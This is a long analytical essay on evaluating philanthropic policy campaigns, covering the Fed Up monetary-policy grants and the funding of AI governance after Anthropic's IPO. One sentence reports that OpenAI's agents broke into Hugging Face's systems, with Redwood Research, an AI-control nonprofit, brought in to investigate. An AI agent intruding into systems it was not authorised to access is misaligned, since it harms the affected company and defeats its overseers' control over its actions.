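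## How funders evaluate policy campaigns

Many funders of policy campaigns share Chuck Feeney's doubt that anyone could tell whether his money had made a real difference. A foundation that funds clinics can open them in randomly chosen villages a year before the rest, then compare how many children fall ill in each group. A campaign for a federal law has no comparison group, and its one result may come ten years after the grant. In a survey described in *Effective Advocacy Evaluation* (Morariu and Brennan, 2009), only 25 percent of 211 advocacy organisations had ever evaluated their advocacy. A former manager at one fund told Morariu and Brennan that many grantees panic when a funder mentions evaluation, because they think it means they must show a policy win.

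### Judgement or measurement

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), Steven Teles, a historian of the conservative legal movement, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official, argued that the tools foundations had developed for judging services were almost useless for politics.

A food bank feeds people every day, so its funder can see within months whether the work is on course. A political cause can stay off the agenda for decades and then move quickly, so in a quiet year a funder cannot tell whether it is about to move. Teles and Schmitt also distrusted the milestones that advocates put in grant proposals. A win in a state ballot measure may be a fluke, a small law may convince politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and an early success can alert opponents.

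Tactics become less effective as opponents learn to counter them and other groups copy them. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed members that a cause had mass support, but it stopped working when every group did it. Lawsuits by public-interest firms were very effective in the 1970s, but less so once their targets had organised to fight back. A tactic that won the last campaign may therefore not work in the next one, so Teles and Schmitt saw little use in lists of best practices.

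Results also come late and may not last. Airline deregulation survived strong early opposition, but the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which seemed momentous at the time, was undone over the following years. Some benefits go to other organisations. A magazine that trains young writers who soon leave for better-known employers has helped its movement, but a funder may see only high staff turnover. Teles and Schmitt thought "dumb luck" might be the main reason Congress passed health reform but not the climate bill.

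Teles and Schmitt wanted funders to rely on a well-informed person instead of a measuring tool. They compared this person to an intelligence analyst, who pieces together official reports, accounts from insiders she only partly trusts, and statements she knows are false. Staff at many conservative foundations worked in a similar way, reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking them for metrics. Teles and Schmitt wanted evaluators to judge organisations more than projects, because a good organisation notices when circumstances change and adapts its tactics in time. They also recommended finding out which groups others in the field listen to. They admitted that this is hard to judge, because groups competing for the same grants rate each other too harshly, friends rate each other too generously, and all advocates exaggerate their own importance.

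Grants should follow a method called spread betting. A funder backs a wide range of organisations and strategies, judges them together over the longest practical period, and accepts many failures if a few notable successes make up for them. This reduces the influence of luck only if the funder makes enough independent bets.

A weakness of trained judgement, which the article does not resolve, is that a foundation may be unable to tell a good judge from a confident one. Someone close enough to a campaign to understand it is also likely to be friendly with the people running it.

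Two professional evaluators, Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation, replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the article cited none of the methods their field had developed for evaluating advocacy over the previous decade. Another evaluator, David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute, conceded in his reply that evaluation can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but he thought it could still show funders and advocates which of their assumptions had been wrong.

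Teles and Schmitt answered that one of the recommended tools gave evaluators 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts to choose from. That choice already took judgement, they said, and evaluators might as well admit it. They also thought the new tools counted gains, such as greater public awareness, but neglected the forces working against them.

In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles and Schmitt said their article was meant to help advocates push back against donors who asked them to show before a campaign began that it would work. Teles was happy for organisations to measure things to improve their own work, but he worried that the figures would turn into an audit once donors started looking at them. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Advocates need to have a bullet ready, but the spin mostly decides the result, so people read too much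 into victories. Schmitt advised evaluating what one actually wants to know, which might not include whether a particular grant was good.

Both sides accepted that no formula can divide up the credit for a law, but they disagreed about how much a structured method adds to good judgement. Small examples give some idea of how much it adds.

### Tracing the steps of one decision

In late 2014 the Fed Up campaign for looser monetary policy, which Open Philanthropy was helping to fund, published open letters about the Dallas and Philadelphia Federal Reserve banks, whose presidents were retiring. The campaign wanted the public to have a say in choosing their replacements. According to Open Philanthropy (2015), soon after the *New York Times* reported on the letters, Dallas announced its president's retirement date and the name of its search firm, and Philadelphia named its search firm and set up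 an email address for public comments.

An evaluator can use process tracing to test whether the letters caused these changes, by asking what evidence each step should have left.

| If the letters caused the change | What the evidence shows | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The banks acted after the letters | They did, soon after the press coverage | A little, since a coincidence would look the same |
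| The changes matched the demands | Partly: more information and a way to comment | Somewhat |
| The banks had no earlier plan to do this | Unknown | An earlier plan would almost refute the claim |
| Bank officials discussed the letters when deciding | Unknown | An internal message saying so would almost prove it |

Methodologists call the first kind of evidence a hoop test, because the claim must pass it to survive, but passing does little to confirm it. They call the last kind a smoking gun, because it would be unlikely to exist if the claim were false. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds and thinks the known evidence is three times as likely if the letters mattered as if they didn't. The probability that they mattered then rises to 75 percent. The factor of three is still a judgement, as Teles and Schmitt would say, but other people can see it and dispute it.

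The campaign also wanted the banks to choose different people, but Open Philanthropy concluded that Fed Up had not greatly influenced who got the jobs in Dallas, Philadelphia or Minneapolis in 2015. It reported that the new Dallas president had been on the board of the search firm hired to find him. An evaluator who asked only whether the campaign had "influenced the selection process" could have mistaken a more open process for a different result.

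### Asking people who were in the room

Interviews can fill some of the gaps in the record. In bellwether interviews, the interviewer asks people who follow politics broadly, such as legislative staff, reporters and business leaders, which issues they expect to matter. They aren't told beforehand which issue the funder cares about. If several bring up the campaign's issue, it has probably reached the agenda. If nobody does, the grantee's list of meetings and press clippings is weaker evidence of the campaign's influence.

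In August 2014, Fed Up took protesters to the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Binyamin Appelbaum, who covered the conference for the *New York Times*, noticed that officials and speakers kept mentioning the protesters. He is a better witness than the campaign's own staff because he had nothing to gain from the grant. But officials can notice a protest without changing their minds about interest rates, and former Fed officials had mixed reactions when reporters later asked them about the campaign.

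Observers also have interests and blind spots. In the health reform campaign, some congressional aides credited the coalition HCAN with keeping the bill alive, while others dismissed the group. A funder therefore needs several observers with different loyalties, including some who opposed the campaign.

### Interim outcomes

Before making a grant, a funder can also write down what it expects to see in a year or two if the plan is working. Open Philanthropy's early support for Fed Up rested on the premises that the campaign could get access to Fed policymakers and attract major press coverage. By the end of 2015, the campaign had met a majority of the 17 members of the committee that sets interest rates, including ten of the 12 regional bank presidents, and had been the subject of a front-page story in the *New York Times*. Open Philanthropy judged that it had exceeded expectations.

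The funder had not put numbers on those expectations, so nobody else can check how far the campaign exceeded them. Its conclusion that the campaign was now less likely to be ignored was suitably limited. The Fed still raised interest rates that December.

Interim outcomes are better at revealing failure than success. A campaign that cannot get a meeting in its first year will probably not change a decision in its third, so a funder has good reason to stop. But a campaign can get every meeting it wants and still lose. MacArthur's nuclear grantees produced good proposals while the treaties they supported were weakening. The funder should also record what opponents do, as Teles and Schmitt advised. Fed Up's meeting with Janet Yellen in November 2014 provoked a critical *Wall Street Journal* editorial and a press conference by a conservative group, neither of which would have appeared in a list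 of the campaign's own achievements.

### Experiments on persuasion

Random assignment does work for evaluating one part of a campaign, the effort to change voters' minds. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla worked with 56 canvassers going door to door in South Florida. They randomly assigned 501 voters to a conversation of about ten minutes that encouraged them to see things from a transgender person's point of view, or one about recycling. They then surveyed both groups several times without mentioning the canvassing.

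The voters who had the first conversation became warmer towards transgender people. The change was larger than the average improvement in Americans' feelings about gay people between 1998 and 2012, and it lasted at least three months. These voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination.

Strong results from persuasion campaigns are rare. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on contacting voters in US general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Contact months before the election sometimes changed minds, but the effect usually faded before voting day. An earlier study had reported large, lasting effects from conversations about same-sex marriage. The journal *Science* retracted it in 2015, after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found strong signs that its data were not genuine.

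Even an excellent experiment on how well a campaign's conversations persuade voters cannot show that they caused a law to pass. Suppose a campaign holds 20,000 conversations in a state with 3 million voters, and each makes the voter 5 percentage points more likely to support a measure. The campaign has gained 1,000 supporters, or about 0.03 percent of the electorate, which would almost never decide a vote. If the measure passes by two points, it would have passed without the conversations, even if the experiment measured their effect correctly. Opponents may also respond to a real campaign when they had no reason to respond to a small trial.

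Experiments that randomly assign legislators instead of voters can measure effects closer to the law itself. In a study published in 2009, Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace law, and found that the emails substantially affected how legislators voted. This is unusually good evidence about one tactic, but a campaign cannot randomly assign the rest of its work, such as drafting the bill or bargaining with the leadership. These experiments are mainly useful to funders for choosing messages and methods before spending most of the money.

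### Forecasts written at the time of the grant

Forecasts can test the trained judgement that Teles and Schmitt wanted funders to rely on. Open Philanthropy made its first numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. When staff recommend a grant, they estimate the probability that a specific event will happen by a given date. *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto 2022) gives the example of an 80 percent chance that a research institute would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers by 1 July 2022. Because the forecast is on record, nobody can later decide that they had hoped for only one.

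By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. The 743 they had marked true or false had an average Brier score of 0.217. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

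Open Philanthropy's staff therefore did only somewhat better than chance. On a list where 68 percent of the events happened, someone who gave every event a 68 percent chance would get about the same score without knowing which ones were more likely. This fits the same data, in which staff judgement was good on average but weak at telling likely events from unlikely ones. GiveWell did a similar check of 198 of the 660 forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, and found a reasonable score but a lot of room for improvement.

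The forecast horizon is a bigger problem for policy grants. About half of Open Philanthropy's forecasts looked ahead two years or less, and only 13 percent looked ahead four years or more. Accuracy did not clearly depend on the horizon, but staff chose what to predict and may have avoided the hardest long-range questions. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) examined past forecasts of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge.

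A funder can score its forecasts of whether laws pass, though no one can score a forecast of how much a grant raised a law's chances. If a grantmaker estimates that 20 unrelated bills each have a 15 percent chance of passing and none passes, the grantmaker was probably too optimistic, since that would happen only 4 percent of the time if the estimates were right. A foundation would need to keep the same staff, or at least the same records, for long enough to compare its forecasts with the outcomes.

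### The Fed Up grants

Open Philanthropy approved its first three grants to Fed Up before it began writing numerical forecasts. But it published its reasoning in unusual detail, so the case shows what an evaluator can learn from a funder that is open about its doubts. The Center for Popular Democracy (CPD), which ran the campaign, reviewed the write-ups before publication.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy had several reasons to expect the campaign to fail. It found that the Fed guarded its independence carefully and that the chair had more influence over its decisions than other members did. Around 1980, protesters had mailed the Fed keys to represent houses that nobody could afford to build, with no apparent effect on interest rates. Open Philanthropy also doubted that it could tell whether the campaign affected monetary policy.

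Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because a few Fed decisions have had enormous effects, such as letting unemployment fall in the late 1990s below the level that many economists thought safe. It wrote that even a chance "below 0.1%" of causing such a change could have a high expected value. It did no formal calculation, but as a rough estimate, a $750,000 grant with a 0.1 percent chance of success breaks even if the change is worth $750 million, a tiny fraction of one percent of annual US output. At a 0.001 percent chance, the change would have to be worth $75 billion, and the evidence could not distinguish between the two probabilities.

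There was a stronger case that the campaign would not have received the money from another funder. The grant was expected to cover about three quarters of the campaign's budget for the year. After Open Philanthropy committed it, CPD cut the planned budget from about $1.5 million to about $1 million, which suggests that no other funder was ready to contribute.

Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to CPD for this work, worth $6.1 million in total. Smaller grants to its lobbying affiliate came on top.

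| Grant | Amount | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $100,000 | Start the campaign and watch it closely |
| 2015 | $750,000 | A small chance of a very large effect |
| 2016 | $1,429,000 | A strong first year; includes $429,000 to match other donors |
| 2017 | $1,100,000 | Keep the campaign going through the next recession |
| 2018 | $1,200,000 | The same |
| 2019 | $600,000 | The same, over two years |
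| 2020 | $465,000 | Build support for full employment during the pandemic |
| Exit grant | $500,000 | About one year of operating costs |

The funder renewed its support in 2017 mainly because it hoped the campaign could prevent "extraordinary harm during the next recession", according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Popular Democracy* (2017).

### Whether policy changed, and whether the grants changed it

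For several years, the Fed mostly did the opposite of what Fed Up wanted, raising interest rates nine times between December 2015 and December 2018. It cut them three times in 2019. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy, it cut them almost to zero and began buying bonds on a huge scale. That August it adopted the new strategy that put more weight on shortfalls in employment. Monetary policy had clearly moved in Fed Up's direction.

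There is some evidence that the campaign helped, but it is weaker. The new strategy came out of a review that the Fed announced in 2018, after Fed Up had been meeting Fed officials for four years. When Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, presented the strategy, he mentioned the benefits of a strong job market for low- and moderate-income communities, which had been the campaign's main theme. But the Fed also had its own reasons for the change, since inflation had been below target for years and unemployment had fallen to about 3.5 percent without pushing prices up. The Fed's emergency measures of March 2020 were similar to steps that central banks took in the same weeks in many countries where Fed Up did not operate.

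In a 2021 interview, Alexander Berger, who had led the grants, said that Open Philanthropy "might've played a small role" in the shift towards looser policy. He counted it as a big win because so much was at stake. A small role in an important change can be worth far more than $6 million, but whether this one was depends on its size, which is a guess.

Open Philanthropy put off evaluating the Fed Up campaign until the next recession, but the pandemic made the campaign's influence harder to see because the shock was so large that almost any Fed would have acted. The calmer years of 2018 and 2019, when officials were debating the new strategy, would have offered more useful evidence. Transcripts of those meetings should now be public, given the Fed's usual five-year delay, and a researcher could search them for references to the workers Fed Up brought to meet officials.

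### Whether the change was good

In 2022, with inflation at its highest in 40 years, two critics challenged the grants on the effective altruism movement's main forum. In *Two tentative concerns about OpenPhil's Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy work*, Remmelt (2022), a self-described amateur, worried that economists' models might fail under monetary stimulus on this scale, and that the Fed tended to loosen policy in bad times without tightening it enough afterwards.

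Hauke Hillebrandt made the more detailed case in *Critique of OpenPhil's macroeconomic policy advocacy*. He accepted that looser policy had probably been right after 2008 and early in the pandemic, but criticised Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to groups in the United States and Europe. He argued that by then looser policy was adding few jobs and a lot of inflation, and that prices had risen faster than wages for about 150 million Americans. He also argued that high US inflation and the resulting interest-rate rises could hurt poorer countries, and that angry voters would turn to populists. Since policy was unlikely to have been exactly right, he asked anyone who denied that it had been too loose whether it should have been even looser.

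Hillebrandt separated the claim that the grants had turned out badly from the claim that Open Philanthropy should have known they would. His evidence for the second claim is mixed. In May 2021, one econometric study estimated a 32 percent chance of inflation above 6 percent in 2022, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers was warning about high inflation. But private forecasters surveyed that month put the chance of inflation above 4 percent at 0.5 percent, so a funder that relied on the consensus would have been wrong along with most economists.

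Peter Favaloro, who oversaw the programme, replied to both critics. He told Remmelt that the funder had considered such risks and had not thought they outweighed the benefits, but was reassessing. He asked Hillebrandt whether the Fed could reduce the risk of inflation without accepting more unemployment. He thought a policy that favours jobs will allow too much inflation at some times to avoid too much unemployment at others. Hillebrandt agreed that this was usually true, but thought the trade-off had become a bad one by 2021. By Favaloro's reasoning, an evaluator should judge the policy over a whole economic cycle, including the 2020 recovery, and not only its worst year.

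Hillebrandt also argued that either the advocacy had loosened policy and so contributed to inflation, or it had been ineffective and was not a big win. He was right that a funder cannot take credit for the jobs and disown the inflation if both came from the same shift. But he left out the possibility that the grants had a small effect on a change that did more good than harm overall. A commenter on Remmelt's post defended the pandemic response in roughly these terms, and Remmelt found some of the defense plausible.

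Later events partly contradicted the critics. The Fed did tighten, raising interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and July 2023. Consumer price inflation had fallen to 3.4 percent by December 2023, and unemployment was still under 4 percent. Hillebrandt's political warning was more accurate. In his most pessimistic scenario, Democrats would lose the House, the Senate and the presidency, and by the end of 2024 they had. But governing parties lost ground in many other countries too, so grants by one American foundation probably explain little of the Democrats' losses.

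Another criticism concerned how Open Philanthropy had chosen a side. Karnofsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that it had backed experts whose values gave full employment more weight, rather than trying to master macroeconomics and correct the Fed. A commenter on Hillebrandt's essay objected that economists who worry more about inflation also care about everyone, but disagree about how the economy works. The objection is serious because, if it is right, the funder settled a technical dispute by asking who seemed to care more about workers. In 2015, after reading widely and speaking to a conservative monetary economist and two former senior Fed officials, staff still did not have a strong sense of why the experts disagreed.

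Open Philanthropy decided to leave around the same time. In May, Karnofsky and Berger (2022) wrote in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that it was winding down its US macroeconomic grants after the country's rapid recovery from the recession. They did not mention inflation, which was close to its peak. The programme turned to Europe and later made exit grants there too. It gave more than $26 million in all, according to Open Philanthropy's *Macroeconomic Stabilization Policy*.

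The funder's exit was consistent with its plan, since the recession it had been waiting for had come and gone. But learning had been one of the original reasons for the grants, and in 2016 the funder had also planned a "more holistic and detailed evaluation" at that point. Two years after the recession, Karnofsky and Berger said only that they hoped to write about the lessons in the future.

Open Philanthropy's clearest mistake was not saying what level of inflation or unemployment would make it stop funding Fed Up. In 2016 it wrote that the campaign might one day keep pressing for low interest rates when Open Philanthropy thought they should be higher, and it accepted that risk. A rule to stop new grants for looser policy once inflation had been above 3 percent for six months would have taken effect in autumn 2021. The 2021 grants that Hillebrandt criticised had already gone out by then,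 so a rule that prevented them would have had to respond to forecasts as well as past inflation.

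## Who funds AI governance and how they choose

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is the most important funder of AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how companies build and use AI. Its largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Coefficient Giving has granted more than $8 billion since 2014, according to Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but that total also includes grants for global health, animal welfare and other causes.

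Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guesses that 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants, for technical research as well as policy. They direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and he expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. At $1 billion, each would direct an average of $17 million to $33 million a year.

### What the main funders want

Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI policy team, says the job includes recruiting founders and designing new grants as well as judging proposals. Coefficient Giving recruits founders publicly through *Project Tailwind*, which invites people to start ambitious safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns".

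Coefficient Giving's earlier $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, shows what this kind of field-building can produce. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). As with the nuclear experts of 1991, funders had paid for the expertise before anyone needed it.

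Coefficient Giving has tended to favour an insider strategy of negotiating with officials and established interests instead of mobilising the public. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on its AI governance grants, defended this on the Effective Altruism Forum. He credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working for years, mostly out of sight. His examples included government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, and controls on chip exports. He thought public argument might be necessary but was a small part of the work. He was partly judging his own side's record, and his list includes no law that needed a hard vote in Congress, where health reformers found organised supporters useful.

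Other funders have picked narrower subjects. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada could make AI safer. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The first application should take under an hour, and the funders promise a reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. The six named advisers include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. The deadline was 23 October, so some applicants may not get a decision until 18 December.

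Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argues for supporting the bodies that test frontier models for governments. It says these teams are small and must grow quickly, and that without good tests, legal requirements would produce only "the appearance of safety". Another fund's *Our grantmaking process* applies hits-based giving to policy. Its example is a niche proposal that governments will probably ignore but that might influence several of them.

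The OpenAI Foundation is much richer than any of these. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values its 26 percent stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. In October 2025 the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", or technical protection against harm from AI. Neither is a campaign for a law, and the foundation would be an odd sponsor of a campaign to regulate AI, since it appoints the board of a company the law would cover.

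Some older foundations have also entered the field. In October 2025, ten of them, including Ford, Mozilla and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million funder collaborative like the one that supported marriage equality. MacArthur had left nuclear security two years earlier. Humanity AI focuses mainly on democracy, work, education and culture, so it overlaps only partly with donors whose main fear is a catastrophe.

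### A grant round, step by step

The main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic. The fund uses several evaluators instead of one programme officer. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, helped build the fund's software. Lightcone has now opened a version called Lightcone Commons to other donors and completed the first round. Earlier versions distributed more than $100 million.

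A round begins with short applications, which applicants can update at any time. Evaluators can also recommend any organisation without waiting for it to apply or for a colleague to agree. They then debate the candidates, and donors can read the records.

Before committing any money, a donor sees the applications and almost all the evaluations. The donor can pick projects personally or assign money to evaluators whose judgement looks good. The software simulates where the money would go under each choice, and a donor who dislikes the result can leave.

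When two donors want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose Ana is giving $6 million and Ben $3 million, and both want to fund a $900,000 project. Ana pays $600,000 and Ben pays $300,000. If only Ben wants a second project, he pays for all of it.

This rule is meant to stop donors from waiting for each other to pay. Without it, Ben could hold back until Ana had paid the full $900,000, then spend his money on something only he cares about. He can still gain by pretending not to want the project, so the rule depends on donors being somewhat honest. Lightcone Commons admits the method is imperfect but calls it "good enough".

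Donors pay a fee of 5 percent of their grants, with 3 percent going to the platform and 2 percent to evaluators. An evaluator who attracts $5 million earns $100,000, whether or not the grants achieve anything. The fee rewards evaluators whom donors trust, which is close to what Teles and Schmitt wanted, but it also rewards persuasiveness. Donors can check evaluators' past recommendations, though it may take years to tell whether a recommendation to fund a policy campaign was good.

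The process suits long shots because a project needs only one enthusiastic evaluator with a willing donor, whereas a committee might reject anything that most members expected to fail. This also makes it easier to fund a harmful project that everyone else has turned down. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worries about a return to 2022, when a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX let many individuals hand out its money quickly, and asks what Lightcone Commons could do to make this go better.

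### Pledges and payments

Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. According to Stan, this is a modelled projection that assumes Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, had earlier estimated at least $37 billion a year. Both figures depend on what investors think AI companies are worth, so they don't independently confirm each other.

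Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out what the company's founders, staff and board have promised.

| Money | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $74 billion | The fund has the shares but no timetable for giving |
| Shares pledged by Anthropic's staff | About $23 billion | Many staff cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
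| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | About $53 billion | Also in shares |
| Founders' pledge of 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion | Not legally binding; shares locked for up to a year |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $130 billion | A holding in OpenAI |
| Anthropic's commitment to Bay Area nonprofits | $50 million | First $500,000 paid |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Given during 2026 |

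The values in the table use slightly different share prices, but together the five big items total almost $400 billion. The owners would have to give away about a tenth of this total each year to reach $40 billion annually, twice the roughly 5 percent that US law requires of private foundations. Berger may be counting other donors too, but the projection still assumes unusually fast giving. Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thought AI donors might feel more urgency.

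Much of the money also can't pay for lobbying, the hardest part of a policy campaign. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. Staff donations often go into donor-advised funds, which have no annual payout requirement and mainly support charities, so the limits on charitable lobbying will usually apply. The founders could pay for lobbying themselves, but they have not decided who will receive their money. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That is tiny beside these sums, but it has been spent on policy, while most of the rest is unspent.

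AI policy could still receive a lot of money. If grantmakers got 2.5 percent of Berger's $40 billion to spend on it, they would have $1 billion a year.

### Money that depends on the companies' value

The first problem with this money is that its value depends on the companies its recipients want governments to regulate. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $87.64 two trading days later. That fall cut the combined value of the fund, the staff pledges and the match by about $16 billion.

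Grantmakers are unsure how much to worry about a crash in the AI industry. Austin Chen, who runs the grant platform Manifund, listed unsettled questions for an AI safety strategy meeting in October and collected comments from about five people. The first question in Chen (2026), *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Anthropic's model Claude had estimated 10 percent, and said their own guess would have been higher. Another suggested asking AI forecasters, which they considered better than people at this.

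If 10 percent is right, the expected loss is only 8 percent, which hardly matters to a donor with billions. It matters more to an organisation with salaries to pay, because the loss would be sudden and hit most of its funders together. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are both heavily exposed to AI. Coefficient Giving's wider programme is too, and Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that even some money for mosquito nets will come from AI holdings.

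One of Chen's commenters replied that a crash might not matter because funding would be "worth much less in that world". If AI stalls, the danger and the need for money both shrink. If it advances quickly, the donors get richer as the need grows, so their shares work as a kind of insurance. Chen pointed out that this insurance would fail if the government shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival's model, because the danger would remain and there would be much less money to address it.

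A crash could also persuade legislators that the warnings had been exaggerated, and campaigns would then lose their audience as well as their funding. Grantees can partly protect themselves by holding reserves and finding donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere. Donors can sell shares once the lockups end and set aside money for several years of grants. Many in effective altruism have had practice planning for lost funding since 2022, when FTX collapsed and grants it had promised went unpaid.

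### Donors with ties to the companies

The same shareholdings give donors a reason to avoid some campaigns. Suppose a fund holds $5 billion of Anthropic stock and pays for a campaign to slow frontier AI. If the campaign succeeds and the share price falls by 20 percent, the fund loses $1 billion. A donor might think the result is worth that loss, but the loss is much larger than the grant.

Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company and once attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why a senior researcher at the funder moved to the company. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that other people should take the lead. Some critics inside the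 movement had long complained that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop those companies.

Moskovitz and Tuna have a reasonable answer to the charge of personal greed, because in early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from selling them. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz also told the *New York Times* that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". But the nonprofit's budget still depends on Anthropic's share price. Tallinn has conceded that it is fair to ask why someone who fears AI invests in it, though he doubts that his money made AI arrive much sooner.

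It is harder to show that the ties have changed any grants. A funder that believes in quiet work with officials would turn down many protest groups even if it owned no shares, and every large funder rejects most proposals. Researchers could use Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, to compare funding for groups that want a halt with funding for groups that work with the companies. But the comparison would leave out rejected applications and groups that never applied because they expected rejection.

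The best protection is probably a second source of money, like the Hollywood donors who paid for the California marriage suit that Gill opposed. Berger said at a public discussion in July that he did not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" as new donors arrive. But if most of the new donors made their money at Anthropic, they will have much the same conflict of interest.

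### An easy target

In September 2026, Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous", according to Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). Forlini thinks opponents of regulation use these attacks to discredit concerns about AI before they lead to laws.

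A small group of donors with similar views makes this easy. A 2024 survey cited by Forlini found that 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left and that their average age was about 32. Moskovitz is one of the largest donors to the Democrats. Old writings are also easy to find. Olson describes a former White House official circulating a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, compared how bad it is for an adult to die with how bad it is for an infant to die.

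Critics can also present the funding network itself as a scandal. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, called for a congressional investigation into what he called the "Anthropic Network". His main example was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which he argued cannot judge Anthropic independently because its funders hold Anthropic shares. Bass offered no evidence that METR had changed a finding to please anyone, and his claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll goes well beyond the fact that the two share funders. But the overlap is real, and a legislator who first hears about it from a grantee's opponent may stop listening to the grantee.

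Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, replies that effective altruism is mostly about other things, such as malaria nets and cheaper housing, and that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone. This is a fair defense of the members, but it does not help a grantee funded by the part of the movement under attack.

The attacks do not seem to have calmed the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and she thinks opposition to AI grew after the campaign began. But the officials may care more about Republican legislators than about voters in general, and a national poll cannot show whether those legislators have become more reluctant to meet a grantee.

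The marriage campaign had Republican donors, an advantage that AI donors could try to copy. Ford and MacArthur bring different views to AI policy, but they would probably not reassure a suspicious Republican senator.

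## What AI policy campaigns have won and lost since 2023

Campaigners for rules on advanced AI had won two state laws, both weaker than the original bills, by the time Trump officials began attacking their donors. They had also helped stop Congress from overriding such state laws. They had not won a federal law, and still haven't. Most of these campaigns never published a budget, so the money column below has gaps.

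| Campaign | Goal | Known money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Make developers of the largest models prevent catastrophes | Over $9 million of earlier general support to one sponsor | Governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Make developers publish safety plans and report incidents | No published total | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Bar the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | No published total | Law, in weaker form |
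| Fight against the federal moratorium, 2025 | Keep Congress from suspending state AI laws | No published total | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Pause and superintelligence statements, 2023 and 2025 | Halt the most dangerous development | No published total; the organiser had hundreds of millions of dollars | No law |
| Midterm elections, 2026 | Elect supporters of AI safeguards | $44.4 million, against $27.9 million from industry groups | Mixed, and mostly along party lines |

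### California's two attempts

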